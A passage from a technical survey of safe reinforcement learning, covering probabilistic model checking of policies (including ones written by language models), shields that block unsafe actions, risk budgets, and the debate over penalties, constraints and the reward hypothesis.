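The policy is less successful at keeping the bridges standing. At least one bridge fails in 3.55% of runs, although another policy could reduce this to zero. The reward may be part of the reason. Each year that the bridges survive earns one point minus a twelfth of a point for each unit spent, except for the final year, which earns nothing. In the second-to-last year, a minor repair that is certain to prevent a collapse is worth its cost only if the risk of collapse is above 1 in 12. An agent that maximises this reward would accept some late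 failures, however long it trained. The deterioration rates are partly invented, so these figures are a test of the method and not forecasts for real bridges.

### Policies that act at random

Many training methods produce policies that choose actions at random. For these policies, COOL-MC at first checked only the most likely action in each state. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) includes every action with positive probability. If the agent moves up with probability 0.3 and moving up leads to a given cell with probability 0.2, this action adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the probability of reaching that cell next.

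In Crazy Climber, a game in which the player has to dodge falling objects, the old method gave a collision probability of 0, but the actual policy collides with probability 1. In two other environments, a road-crossing game and a collision grid, the methods agreed to two decimal places or better. Including every action is also slower. In Crazy Climber, the chain grew from 8,192 to 40,960 states, and the calculation time rose from about 2 minutes to 22.

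A player that eventually collides with probability 1 may still take a long time to do so, because "eventually" has no time limit. An agent with a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake at every step makes one within 100 steps in only 9.5% of runs, but is certain to make one if the task never ends. Agents trained with an entropy reward are especially prone to this because the reward keeps every action possible. For a task without an end, the probability of a fatal mistake within a fixed number of steps is usually more useful to the designer.

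### Language models as policies

COOL-MC can check any policy that maps each state to an action, including a language model. In October 2025, Gross and colleagues described each state in a prompt and asked five small open models, with up to 7 billion parameters, for the next action. They fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always produced the same answer.

With three of the five models, the taxi ran out of fuel with probability 1, although the prompt included the gas station's location and an instruction to avoid running out. With the other two, the taxi never ran out, but it never completed a job either. Completing a job would have made the chain branch, because the next passenger appears at random, and every state in these two chains had a single successor. The prompt did not mention passengers, so this is little evidence of whether the models could have served them.

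On the frozen lake, four of the models fell into the water with probabilities from 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth, Mistral, never fell, but it could reach only four cells, too few for a path to the goal. Its policy scored perfectly on the researchers' query about falling, but it could not have met a requirement to reach the goal without falling into the water.

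By November 2026, much larger models were writing successful policies. Gross asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro to write all the weights of a small neural network, without trial-and-error training. Each model received the environment's code, the PCTL requirement and a short description of the task.

This is possible because simple networks can represent rules exactly. The function relu(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. For a whole number of fuel units, the expression

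relu(*fuel* − 3) − relu(*fuel* − 4)

is 1 if the tank holds at least 4 units and 0 if it holds fewer. A language model can combine such switches into rules, for example that a taxi with a passenger and little fuel should drive to the gas station.

Gross ran each model three times on the frozen lake, the taxi and a simplified stock market. All 18 networks reached the highest possible probability of success on the first attempt, including two taxi networks that chose an optimal action in only 39% of the states. Their mistakes did no harm because they occurred in states that the taxi never enters or where the mistakes do not affect the outcome.

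All six runs with the fuel-reserve requirement also succeeded, but one shows that the share of optimal actions can be misleading. The first network in that run met the requirement with probability 1, although it selected an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then received a list of the network's mistakes and edited the weights, which raised the share to 98.4% but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. The first job begins the same way in every episode, so a single wrong action there can make every episode fail. After the model checker reported the failure, DeepSeek-V4-Pro repaired the network in one attempt.

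Gross also tested the six taxi networks from the first experiment on a version of the task with three jobs. Four completed the third job with probability 1 and two with probability 0. The environment behaves the same until the second job is done, so the two failures must come from states that the original check did not need to cover. Four of the six networks met the fuel-reserve requirement, although the model had not received it, and the other two met it with probability 0.

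Progress since 2025 is large, but the two experiments are not directly comparable. The earlier models were much smaller and had to choose each action from a short prompt, while the later ones could read the complete rules and plan a whole policy. The environments are also public, so they may have been in the models' training data. Writing long lists of numbers remained error-prone. Of the 95 answers, 40 contained a network with the wrong shape, usually because a matrix had a few rows too many or too few. COOL-MC caught these errors before the model checker ran.

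### What a proof covers

A verified probability is exact for the model, apart from a small numerical error. To allow for this error, Gross accepted 0.9999 as meeting a requirement of 1. The model's own errors can be much larger. If each move in the corridor succeeded with probability 0.75 instead of 0.8 and led to a fall with probability 0.15, the agent would reach the goal in 69% of runs, not 79%. The model checker cannot detect such a mistake, or a fuel leak or blocked road that the designer left out of the model.

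In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) checked a sepsis treatment policy on a model based on about 17,000 patient records. The policy had a survival probability of 0.8751, the highest possible in that model. But in 93.4% of the states, the most important input was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. Gross suspects the policy may continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. This works in the model but may fail for patients who differ from those in the records, which date from 2001 to 2012.

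The proof also covers only the property as written. The fuel-reserve requirement sets no time limit, so a taxi that took a thousand actions to complete its two jobs could still meet it. The requirement also allows the taxi to run out of fuel immediately after the second job.

Finally, the result applies only to the model's start state. On the frozen lake, the trained policy of Gross and colleagues reaches the goal with probability 0.82 from the usual start, but 0.76 from a cell closer to the holes. A designer who expects several starting points can have the model draw one at random, as the bridge and sepsis models do. The result is then an average, so a success probability of 0.99 could mean that the policy always fails from one start in a hundred. If every start matters, the designer has to check each one separately.

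## Blocking unsafe actions while the agent learns

A model checker can reject an unsafe policy before anyone uses it, but by then the agent may have failed thousands of times in training. In a simulation those failures only use computing time, but a real drone cannot crash thousands of times. From the first training run onwards, a shield prevents such failures by removing unsafe actions before the agent can take them.

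### Why penalties come too late

An agent learns from a penalty only after it has failed. In the two-route example with *F* = 21, the two routes' returns differ by 0.1 points. The agent needs about 8,600 runs on the short route to estimate that route's return to within this difference, and about 860 of those runs end in the hole. With *F* = 100, about 17 runs and two falls are enough. No penalty can reduce the number of falls to zero, because the agent has no evidence of the danger before its first fall.

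Lagrangian methods have the same problem. In the example in "Limits on expected cost", the agent takes the short route for 20 rounds before the multiplier is high enough to make it switch. With 100 runs per round, it falls about 200 times during those rounds.

In their review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues add that penalties do not guarantee safety after training either, when the agent takes only the actions it considers best.

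### Building a shield

A designer builds a shield in three steps:

1. Model the part of the environment that matters for safety.
2. For each state and action, calculate the lowest probability of failure that the agent can still achieve after taking that action.
3. Remove the actions for which this probability is too high.

The model can be much smaller than the full environment because it leaves out the rewards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) describes a shield for the video game PAC-MAN, in which the player collects dots and avoids ghosts. The remaining dots affect the score but not the danger, and leaving them out reduces one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². The researchers estimated how the ghosts move by observing them in smaller mazes. For the taxi with a fuel tank, a shield against running out of fuel needs only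 the taxi's cell and fuel level, which gives at most 275 states instead of 8,576.

The second step uses a version of the Bellman equation with risk in place of reward:

risk(s,a) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) minₐ′ risk(s′,a′)

Unsafe states have a risk of 1. The minimum means the agent acts as safely as possible from the next state on. In the two-route example, the risk at the start is 0.1 for the short route, 0 for the long route and 1 for the adjacent hole.

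If the designer does not know the probabilities, or wants to rule out all risk, the shield can assume that chance events will turn out as badly as possible. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery drone that the wind may push off course. The algorithm starts from the cells with buildings and works backwards, marking a cell as dangerous if the wind could cause a crash from there whatever the drone does. The shield then removes every action that might lead to a dangerous cell. The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the model.

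### Offering safe actions or overriding unsafe ones

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. This is easy to add to learning algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions, as several common ones do. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one, so it works with any algorithm.

Overriding the agent's actions can make it learn the wrong values. Suppose the agent in the two-route example chooses the short route, but a post-shield sends it along the long one, and the agent receives a return of 5. If the algorithm credits this return to the short route, the agent learns that the short route is worth 5 and never leads to a fall. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action the shield selected. They also suggest replacing an unsafe choice with a similar action, or with the agent's second choice,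 to disturb exploration less.

### The rule of the probabilistic shield

Requiring zero risk may leave the agent with no actions at all, for example on slippery ice. Jansen and colleagues therefore compare each action with the safest one available. Their shield keeps action *a* in state *s* if

δ × risk(s,a) ≤ minₐ′ risk(s,a′).

The designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the shield keeps only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it blocks nothing. At δ = 0.5 it keeps actions with up to twice the risk of the safest one. The shield always leaves at least one action available.

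In the two-route example, the lowest risk is 0 because the long route is completely safe. The shield allows the short route only if δ × 0.1 ≤ 0, so any δ above 0 blocks it. A designer who would accept a 10% risk cannot set that limit with this rule. If the long route had a risk of 0.02, the shield would allow the short route for any δ up to 0.2.

Later work uses rules without this jump. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) allow an action if its probability of staying safe is at least λ times that of the safest action. Könighofer and colleagues set an absolute limit ε on the risk after each action.

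| Rule | The short route is allowed if |
|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | δ = 0 |
| Tappler and colleagues | λ is at most 0.9 |
| Könighofer and colleagues | ε is at least 0.1 |

In practice, all three groups calculate the risk over a limited number of steps. Jansen and colleagues do this because the probability of failure over an unlimited time is often 1, and because errors in the model accumulate. But a shield with a short horizon can detect a risk too late for the agent to avoid it. The fall on the short route happens on the fourth move, so a shield that looks three moves ahead lets the agent set off, and once on the route the agent has no alternative. With a battery of 8 units, a shield has to look at least eight moves ahead to keep the agent off the long route.

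Jansen and colleagues trained agents for 300 episodes with a horizon of ten steps. In a small maze with one ghost, the share of games won rose from 4% without a shield to 84% with one. With two ghosts it rose from 4% to 40%, and with three from 1% to 7%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, neither agent won a game, because the ghosts could encircle the player in ways that the shield could not detect ten steps ahead. The shielded agent still scored 340 points, compared with −129 for the unshielded agent. In a warehouse task, shielding the eight crossings closest to the exit raised a forklift's success rate from 16% to 71%.

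### Why a limit per step does not limit the run

Könighofer and colleagues use a chain of four steps to explain the problem. At each step, action A is safe and action B leads to failure with probability 0.1. The designer wants the probability of failure over all four steps to be at most 0.1.

Before each step, the shield finds that the agent could take B now and A from then on, for a total risk of 0.1, so it allows B. At the next step it makes the same calculation and allows B again. An agent that takes B at all four steps fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, although each action meets the limit. Over 20 steps, the probability would be 88%.

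The shield could instead forbid B altogether, but in other environments such a strict rule can leave the agent with no allowed action even though safe policies exist. It could also allow B only once. Könighofer and colleagues consider such shields hard to compute, and conservative because they restrict the agent for past risks that did no harm. They prefer the first version and accept its weakness.

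Jansen and colleagues' rule would block B here because A has no risk, but it has the same weakness when every action is risky. They acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still make failure highly probable.

### A risk budget for the whole run

Limiting risk over a whole run requires a record of the risk the agent has already taken, just as limiting fuel use requires a record of the fuel used. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026), a conference tutorial, describes three ways to keep this record.

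The simplest method is to set a decreasing series of limits in advance, one for each step, that add up to at most ε. The probability of failure over the run is then at most ε. In the chain above, the agent could take B only on the first step, and only if the designer assigned the entire 0.1 to that step.

An adaptive budget starts at ε and changes with the agent's actions. The shield allows an action if its risk is within the current budget. After the move, the new budget is the lowest achievable risk in the new state plus any part of the old budget that the action didn't use. If the agent in the chain takes A, its budget remains 0.1. If it takes B and survives, its budget is 0 and it has to take A from then on.

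The limit holds because the budget stays the same on average. With probability 0.1, taking B makes failure certain and the agent's budget becomes 1. Otherwise the budget becomes 0, so the average is still 0.1. Every failed run has a budget of at least 1, so if more than a fraction ε of runs failed, the average budget would exceed ε.

The third method also lets the agent decide where to spend its budget. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a number *q* to the state, the highest probability of failure allowed from there on. The agent chooses an action and a new limit for every state to which the action may lead. The shield enforces two conditions:

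- The average of the new limits, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most *q*.
- No new limit is below the lowest achievable risk in that state.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that meets these conditions, even an untrained one at the start of training, keeps the risk of the whole run within the initial limit. They also prove that the best shielded policy is the best of all safe policies if the lowest risks are exact. In practice, the shield uses slight overestimates of these risks, because underestimates would invalidate the safety guarantee.

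The agent may also choose between two actions at random. In the two-route example with a limit of 0.05, it cannot always take the short route, which needs a limit of 0.1. But it can toss a fair coin between the short route with a limit of 0.1 and the long route with a limit of 0, because these limits average 0.05. This is the optimal policy from "Limits on expected cost", with a return of 6, but the limit now also holds during training.

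Goodall and colleagues show why the agent should decide for itself how to distribute the risk. In their example, the risk limit is 0.5 and chance sends the agent to one of two states, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. If taking a risk earns reward only in the rarer state, the agent can set its limit to 1 there and 0 in the other state. If taking a risk in the more common state earns 1,000 points, the agent should set its limit to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, there and 0 in the rarer state. The adaptive budget would be 0.5 in both states.

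Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shield in several grid worlds, a version of PAC-MAN and a task with a limited resource. In that task, the agent fills a data buffer for 40 steps and loses a point whenever the buffer is empty. The probability that it uses the fast setting more than 20 times must be at most 0.001. The shielded agents stayed safe throughout training in every environment. They also earned more reward than agents trained with constrained policy optimisation or a Lagrange multiplier, which seemed to learn the limits but struggled to collect rewards. However, the shield started with a model of the dangers, which the other methods had to discover.

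Shielding slowed learning most in a grid where the agent has to cross a field of lava. An unshielded agent immediately learned to walk straight ahead, which was the quickest way to the goal but exceeded the risk limit of 0.01. The shielded agent first had to find a bridge or a way around the lava.

### Learning the shield from experience

Tappler and colleagues build a shield without starting from a model of the environment. Their agent explores for 1,000 episodes, and an algorithm then builds a model from the recorded runs. The model contains only the type of ground and whether there is a pit in a neighbouring cell. The researchers calculate a shield from this model, let the agent explore for another 1,000 episodes with the shield active, and repeat the process 30 times.

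They tested this on 24 slippery grids: three layouts in eight sizes each. The agent earns 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 100 for falling into a pit and 0.5 for each step. The shield looks two steps ahead and uses a λ of 0.95. Each result is an average over 30 repetitions.

In the "zigzag" layout, the direct route to the goal crosses slippery cells next to pits. The shield made almost no difference on the three smallest grids. On the fourth-smallest, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents took about twice as long. On the two largest, unshielded agents did not reach the goal consistently even after 30,000 episodes. A layout with walls gave similar results. In the third layout, "slippery shortcuts", the shield hardly changed the return or the number of falls at any size, probably because the best paths stay further from the pits.

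A learned shield does not prevent the first accidents, because it initially allows every action. During training, it treats actions with unknown effects as harmless so that the agent can explore. Early in training, the average return on the zigzag grids was about −100, so almost every run ended in a pit. Tappler and colleagues recommend treating every unknown action as unsafe once training ends. On the largest zigzag grid, the number of falls still varied widely between repetitions at the end of training, and the researchers suspect that some of the learned models lacked relevant information.

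Three newer methods also avoid a complete model:

- Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the transition probabilities while the agent explores and calculate the shield from them. They name two open problems: when to recalculate it, and how to balance exploration and safety.
- *ProSh* (2025) combines a risk budget in the state with a learned estimate of the risk. Its guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate, and the theory covers only deterministic environments.
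- Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, estimate whether a whole sequence of actions will end safely, instead of only the next step or two. In simulated navigation tasks, training was considerably safer than with a step-by-step shield, and the agents performed the tasks equally well.

### Assured reinforcement learning

A designer can fix the outline of a policy and let the agent learn the details, instead of judging single actions. *Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies* (Mason, Calinescu and colleagues, 2017) applies this approach to an agent that collects flags in a building with security cameras at some doorways. If a camera detects the agent, the run ends and the agent loses its flags. The designers require the agent to reach the exit with probability at least 0.75 and collect more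 than two flags on average.

Mason and colleagues first built a coarse model in which every room is a single location, giving it 448 states instead of the full environment's 14,976. They then drew 10,000 policies for this model at random, and a model checker found that 14 met both requirements. They picked three of these with different balances of safety and flags. During training, the agent could move between rooms only as the chosen policy allowed, but it still had to learn where the flags were and how best to pass the cameras.

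| Policy for the rooms | Probability of reaching the exit | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 4.01 |
| A | 0.90 | 2.85 |
| B | 0.81 | 3.62 |
| C | 0.78 | 4.50 |

With policy C, the agent was safer and more successful than the unrestricted agent, and it needed only 100,000 training episodes instead of 20 million. The unrestricted agent had therefore not found the best policy for its own reward, and training it for more than a billion episodes did not improve it.

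Mason and colleagues argue that a reward function cannot express their requirements, because an agent maximises its reward rather than keeping it within a range. The experiment is only weak evidence for this, because it tested a single reward function, with a penalty of 1 for being caught. A larger penalty might have produced a safer agent.

The method also does not guarantee safety during training. The coarse model assumes that the agent passes each camera at the point where detection is least likely, but the agent has not yet learned to do this. Room A has only one door, so the agent passes its camera twice. At the best point, it remains undetected both times with probability 0.94², or about 0.88. In full view of the camera, the probability is 0.82², or about 0.67, which is already below the required 0.75.

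### Shields for batteries

The minimum safe levels from "Agents that can recharge" are enough to build a shield that keeps the agent from running out of charge. The shield allows an action if the charge left afterwards is at least the minimum safe level of every state the action may lead to. The agent can maximise any reward by choosing among the allowed actions. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes a similar use in electricity grids, where a shield replaces actions that would completely drain or fill a storage battery.

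A designer who wants to prevent several kinds of failure should calculate one shield for all of them. Take the version of the two-route example with a battery of 8 units and a charger 6 moves from both the start and the goal. If falling into a hole and running out of charge both count as failures, the risks are:

| Charge at the start | Short route | Route through the charger | Long route | Adjacent hole |
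|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With 8 units, the rule of Jansen and colleagues allows only the route through the charger, for any δ above 0. With 5 units, the short route is now the safest choice, so the rule allows it and blocks the others if δ is above 0.1. An absolute limit of 0.05 would block every action for the agent with 5 units. Two separate shields that each required zero risk would do the same, since one would block the short route because of the hole and the other would block the routes that are too long.

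*Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný, 2022) extends battery shields to agents that can only partly observe their state, which the work on consumption MDPs had left open. The shield blocks any action that might eventually exhaust the agent's resource. A search algorithm then plans among the remaining actions to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. The earlier robot is either 2 or 6 moves from its charger, so a cautious shield has to allow for 6 and make the robot turn back while it still has 6 units.

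### Objections and replies

The main objection to shields is that they need a model, which designers often lack. Könighofer and colleagues reply that the model needs to cover only what matters for safety and, for an absolute shield, does not need probabilities. Software can also generate the model for some simulated environments. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a grid-world benchmark, so users do not have to write or even inspect the model. Modeling an unknown physical environment requires data, and collecting it can lead to safety violations, like the falls in the experiments of Tappler and colleagues. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that an agent could gather the data without violations if the designer already had a policy that remained safe while exploring.

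Large state spaces are a second difficulty. For the largest PAC-MAN maze, Jansen and colleagues needed about 270,000 model-checking calculations, which took five and a half hours on one processor core. They kept this feasible by calculating the shield for each state separately and ignoring ghosts too far away to reach the player within ten steps. According to Könighofer and colleagues, current methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more. Tappler and colleagues describe another approach, which is to use the time between two decisions to analyse only the upcoming actions.

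The most serious objection is that a wrong model gives false assurance. Suppose the long route in the two-route example has a hole that is missing from the model, and the agent falls into it in 30% of runs. The shield triples the risk by blocking the short route. An unshielded agent with a failure penalty would eventually learn from its falls to take the short route, but the shield prevents this. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that all guarantees are relative to the model. Recalculating the shield from new data, as Brorholt and colleagues do, can correct such an error, but only after some accidents.

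Finally, an agent may come to depend on its shield. Suppose the move cost in the two-route example is 1.5 and a pre-shield allows only the long route, which returns −5. The agent never tries the two blocked routes, so their Q-values stay at their initial value of 0. If someone removes the shield after training, the agent prefers both to the long route and may walk straight into the adjacent hole.

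Könighofer and colleagues say this division of labour can make the reward function simpler, because the agent does not have to learn what the shield enforces. They intend the shield to remain in place after training. If it cannot, they suggest combining it with a penalty for risky actions. With a post-shield, for example, the agent could lose points whenever it proposes an unsafe action, so it would learn to avoid the hole without ever falling in. A model checker can then test the policy without the shield.

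A strict shield can also keep the agent from discovering good policies. In an experiment by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone had to deliver a package past buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that the wind would displace it. With a risk limit of 0 over the next 20 steps, the drone took a long detour and earned less. With limits of 0.03 and 0.05, it flew between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded drone. It also learned faster and earned more than with no shield or with the strictest one. When an agent stops making progress, Jansen and colleagues suggest lowering δ until the agent advances again.

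## Choosing between penalties and constraints

Without a model of the environment, a designer cannot run a model checker or build a shield before training starts, which leaves training the agent with either a fixed penalty or a limit that the training procedure enforces. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that a fixed penalty is often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. They write about deep learning in general, but their objection also applies to the failure penalty *F*, because it is a fixed weight on the probability of a fall. They accept penalties for things the designer would merely prefer to avoid.

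### The case against fixed penalties

Sometimes no penalty coefficient gives the right answer. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate this by minimising cos *x* for *x* between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin *x* below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is *x* = π/6. If the designer replaces the limit with a penalty, the problem becomes minimising cos *x* + *c* sin *x*, where *c* is the penalty coefficient. The result is π/2 for every *c* below 1, which breaks the limit, and 0 for every *c* above 1, which keeps sin *x* much further below the limit than necessary. At *c* = 1 the two tie, and π/6 is still worse than both.

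The same can happen to an agent that may not act at random. Suppose the two-route example also has a medium route of 8 moves with a 0.05 chance of a fall on the last one. If the designer accepts a risk of 0.05, this is the best single route, because it returns 5.5 and the long route only 5. The table shows the expected returns for four failure penalties:

| *F* | Short route | Medium route | Long route |
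|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 30 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

No penalty *F* makes the medium route the best choice, because it beats the long route only if *F* is below 10 and the short route only if *F* is above 30.

An agent that can choose between routes at random does not need the medium route, because mixing the other two gives a return of 6 at the same risk. For such an agent, the right penalty coefficient at least makes this mixture one of the best policies, though not the only one (see "Limits on expected cost").

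Even when a suitable penalty coefficient exists, finding it can take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues describe a neural network in which at least half of the parameters had to be zero. The first two runs left 25% and 85% of the parameters nonzero, and five more runs were needed to find a coefficient that left close to 50%. According to the paper, a constrained method can reach the target in one run.

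In a second test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 penalty coefficients across six orders of magnitude, and none came within one percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest gave at most 54% and the other six at least 75%. They also used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a Lagrange multiplier, and 15 of them met the target. The constrained classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the penalised one closest to the target. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might find a coefficient that works, so the test shows only that the step size is easier to choose than the coefficient.

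A limit is also easier to reuse on new tasks than a coefficient. In the two-route example, the failure penalty needed to make the agent take the safe route depends on the move cost, but a limit of 0.05 on the probability of a fall means the same thing at any move cost.

Their last objection is that penalties weaken accountability. If an engineer lowers *F* from 25 to 15, the fall rate of the optimal policy rises from 0 to 10%, but the change looks like routine tuning. Raising a limit from 0 to 0.1 has the same effect but makes it clear that the rule is now weaker. Ramirez and colleagues note that one can still measure a penalised agent's fall rate but has no stated level to compare it with. A designer could fix this without changing the training method, by writing down the maximum acceptable fall rate and testing the finished agent against it.

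### Counterarguments and replies

Ramirez and colleagues discuss five counterarguments. They largely accept the first, that a penalty may describe the problem better than a constraint. If no clear threshold separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, a hard limit imposes one that is not part of the problem.

Two other arguments for fixed penalties are practical. They work with standard training software, and moderate tuning often gives acceptable results. Ramirez and colleagues reply that a multiplier method can use most of the same software. In their paper's two timing tests, it slowed each run by about 5% and 2%. They add that where compliance is mandatory, an acceptable compromise does not necessarily meet the requirement.

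The fourth counterargument is that constrained problems are hard to solve. Multipliers can oscillate or diverge, and the fixes add more settings to tune. Even the cosine example needs a damped update like that of Stooke and colleagues, because the ordinary multiplier update does not converge on it. Ramirez and colleagues reply that the solution is to develop better constrained methods, and that the penalised problem is just as irregular and noisy. This is fair for neural networks, but less so for small grid worlds. A small MDP with a fixed penalty is still an ordinary MDP that Q-learning can solve, but the Bellman equation no longer applies when the problem has a limit on expected cost.

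Finally, a model that meets a limit on its training data may break it on new data, whether it was trained with a constraint or a penalty. In *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach*, Lanzillotta, Albisani and colleagues (2026) favour explicit constraints but say that neither approach guarantees compliance on new data.

Their own method nevertheless uses penalties, of a kind that Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exclude from their criticism. It penalises only the amount by which a quantity exceeds its limit, squares that amount, and raises the weight τ in stages. In the two-route example, an agent that mixes the two routes and falls with probability *p* has a return of 5 + 20*p*, for *p* up to 0.1. Suppose the designer subtracts

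(τ/2)(*p* − 0.05)²

whenever *p* is above 0.05. For τ of at least 400, the best *p* is then 0.05 + 20/τ. This is 7% for τ = 1,000 and 5.2% for τ = 10,000, so the agent approaches the limit gradually and does not jump from one route to the other. A failure penalty cannot do this because it applies to single falls. The squared penalty depends on the fall rate over many runs, so the environment could not pay it out as an ordinary reward.

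Lanzillotta and colleagues apply their method to limits that every training example must meet, and test it on a network that adds watermarks to medical images. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the method converges to points that satisfy the usual first-order conditions for a constrained optimum, though these points may not be the best solutions overall.

### The case for a single reward

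The main practical advantage of a single reward is that many algorithms can use it. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out that researchers have historically used rewards largely because they make computation easier, and little because of the range of goals they can express. A reward that depends only on the latest step suits dynamic programming, the family of methods built on the Bellman equation.

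Constrained methods also benefit from a better understanding of single-reward problems, because multiplier methods train the policy with the same algorithms. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* therefore recommends that researchers prioritize understanding these problems.

A reward can also reflect how serious each harm is. A designer might subtract 20 points for a stranded robot and 200 for a broken one, so the agent can weigh these harms against each other and against delay. Two separate limits do not specify which one takes priority if the agent cannot meet both.

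A small MDP with penalties always has a best policy, but a set of limits may be impossible to meet. Suppose the long route in the two-route example is closed and the limit on falls is 0.05. The remaining choices have risks of 0.1 and 1, so no policy complies. With any failure penalty, the agent takes the short route because it is the less bad choice. Under a multiplier method it does the same, but the multiplier keeps rising. Ramirez and colleagues consider this a useful warning, because a multiplier that keeps growing often means that the agent cannot meet the constraint.

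Another drawback of limits is that the agent has no reason to be careful while it stays below them. At a move cost of 0.2, the short route returns 8.2 and the long one 8. With a limit of 0.05, the optimal agent still takes the short route half the time, accepting a 5% chance of a fall to gain 0.1 points on average. A failure penalty of 5 would keep it on the long route. Designers can combine the two, with a penalty that discourages every fall and a limit on how many the agent may have.

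### The dispute over the reward hypothesis

These arguments concern convenience, but researchers also disagree about whether a single reward could express every goal in principle, as the reward hypothesis holds. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) drew renewed attention to this question by proposing a related idea, that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximising a reward in a rich environment. A squirrel that minimises hunger, for example, needs perception to identify nuts, planning to store them and memory to find them again. Silver and colleagues distinguish this idea from the reward hypothesis in a footnote. An agent could acquire all these abilities from one reward even if some other goals had no equivalent reward.

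They do say that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that methods for the general problem of maximizing a single reward will also solve special cases such as learning with several objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with only one entry. Their main mathematical objections are that a weighted sum can miss some of the best trade-offs, such as the medium route above, and that no single number can represent a strict order of priorities.

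Vamplew and colleagues also see practical benefits in keeping objectives separate. Suppose an agent has learned each route's fall probability and number of moves. If the designer raises *F* from 10 to 30, the agent can switch to the long route at once, while an agent that has learned only total returns must retrain. After an accident, the first agent can also report which trade-off it made. The designer still has to add a rule for using the separate signals, such as the limits in a constrained MDP, because the signals alone do not restrict the agent.

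*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) later gave exact conditions for expressing a goal as rewards. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over runs. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, the goal is equivalent to maximising the expected value of some score for the whole run. One can always turn such a score into rewards by setting the reward at each step to the change in score, but these rewards may depend on everything that has happened so far.

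Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom to get a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action. Under this axiom, putting the same step before two different runs may shrink the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1, but may not reverse the preference. That factor serves as the discount factor for the step. They prove that the five axioms are necessary and sufficient for such a reward, and provide a version of the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

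Several goals from earlier sections break one of these axioms:

| Goal | Axiom it breaks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The highest return with at most a 0.05 chance of a fall | Independence: mixing two options equally with a third does not change their order | The long route ranks above the short one, so it should also rank above a coin toss between the two, but the goal favours the coin toss |
| Safety first, speed second | Continuity: some gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one | Any gamble that includes a fall is worse than a slow, safe arrival, however unlikely the fall |
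| A fixed loss of 20 for any run that exceeds a budget of 8 units | The fifth axiom | Using 8 units to earn 10 points is normally better than doing nothing, but worse if an earlier step has already used 8 |

The first row has the widest consequences. For any reward, even one that depends on the whole history, the expected return of the coin toss is the average of the returns on the two routes, so it can't be higher than both. No reward can therefore make the coin toss the only best policy, although it is the best one within the limit. This supports Gross's view that some safety requirements have no equivalent reward, and here it holds even if rewards can use memory.

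The problem in the second row matters less in practice. No reward reproduces the complete order of priorities, but a designer usually needs only the best policy, and any *F* above 20 selects it in the two-route example. The third problem disappears once the state records the remaining budget (see "Budgets that no run may exceed").

A fourth axiom, completeness, requires either a preference or indifference between any two options. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must therefore give up goals with incomparable or incommensurable values. A designer who cannot say how many broken robots are as bad as one injured person would still have to pick a number.

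*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward based only on the current step. It also provides efficient algorithms that determine whether such a reward exists for a given task and environment and, if so, construct it. The results assume a finite environment that the designer knows exactly.

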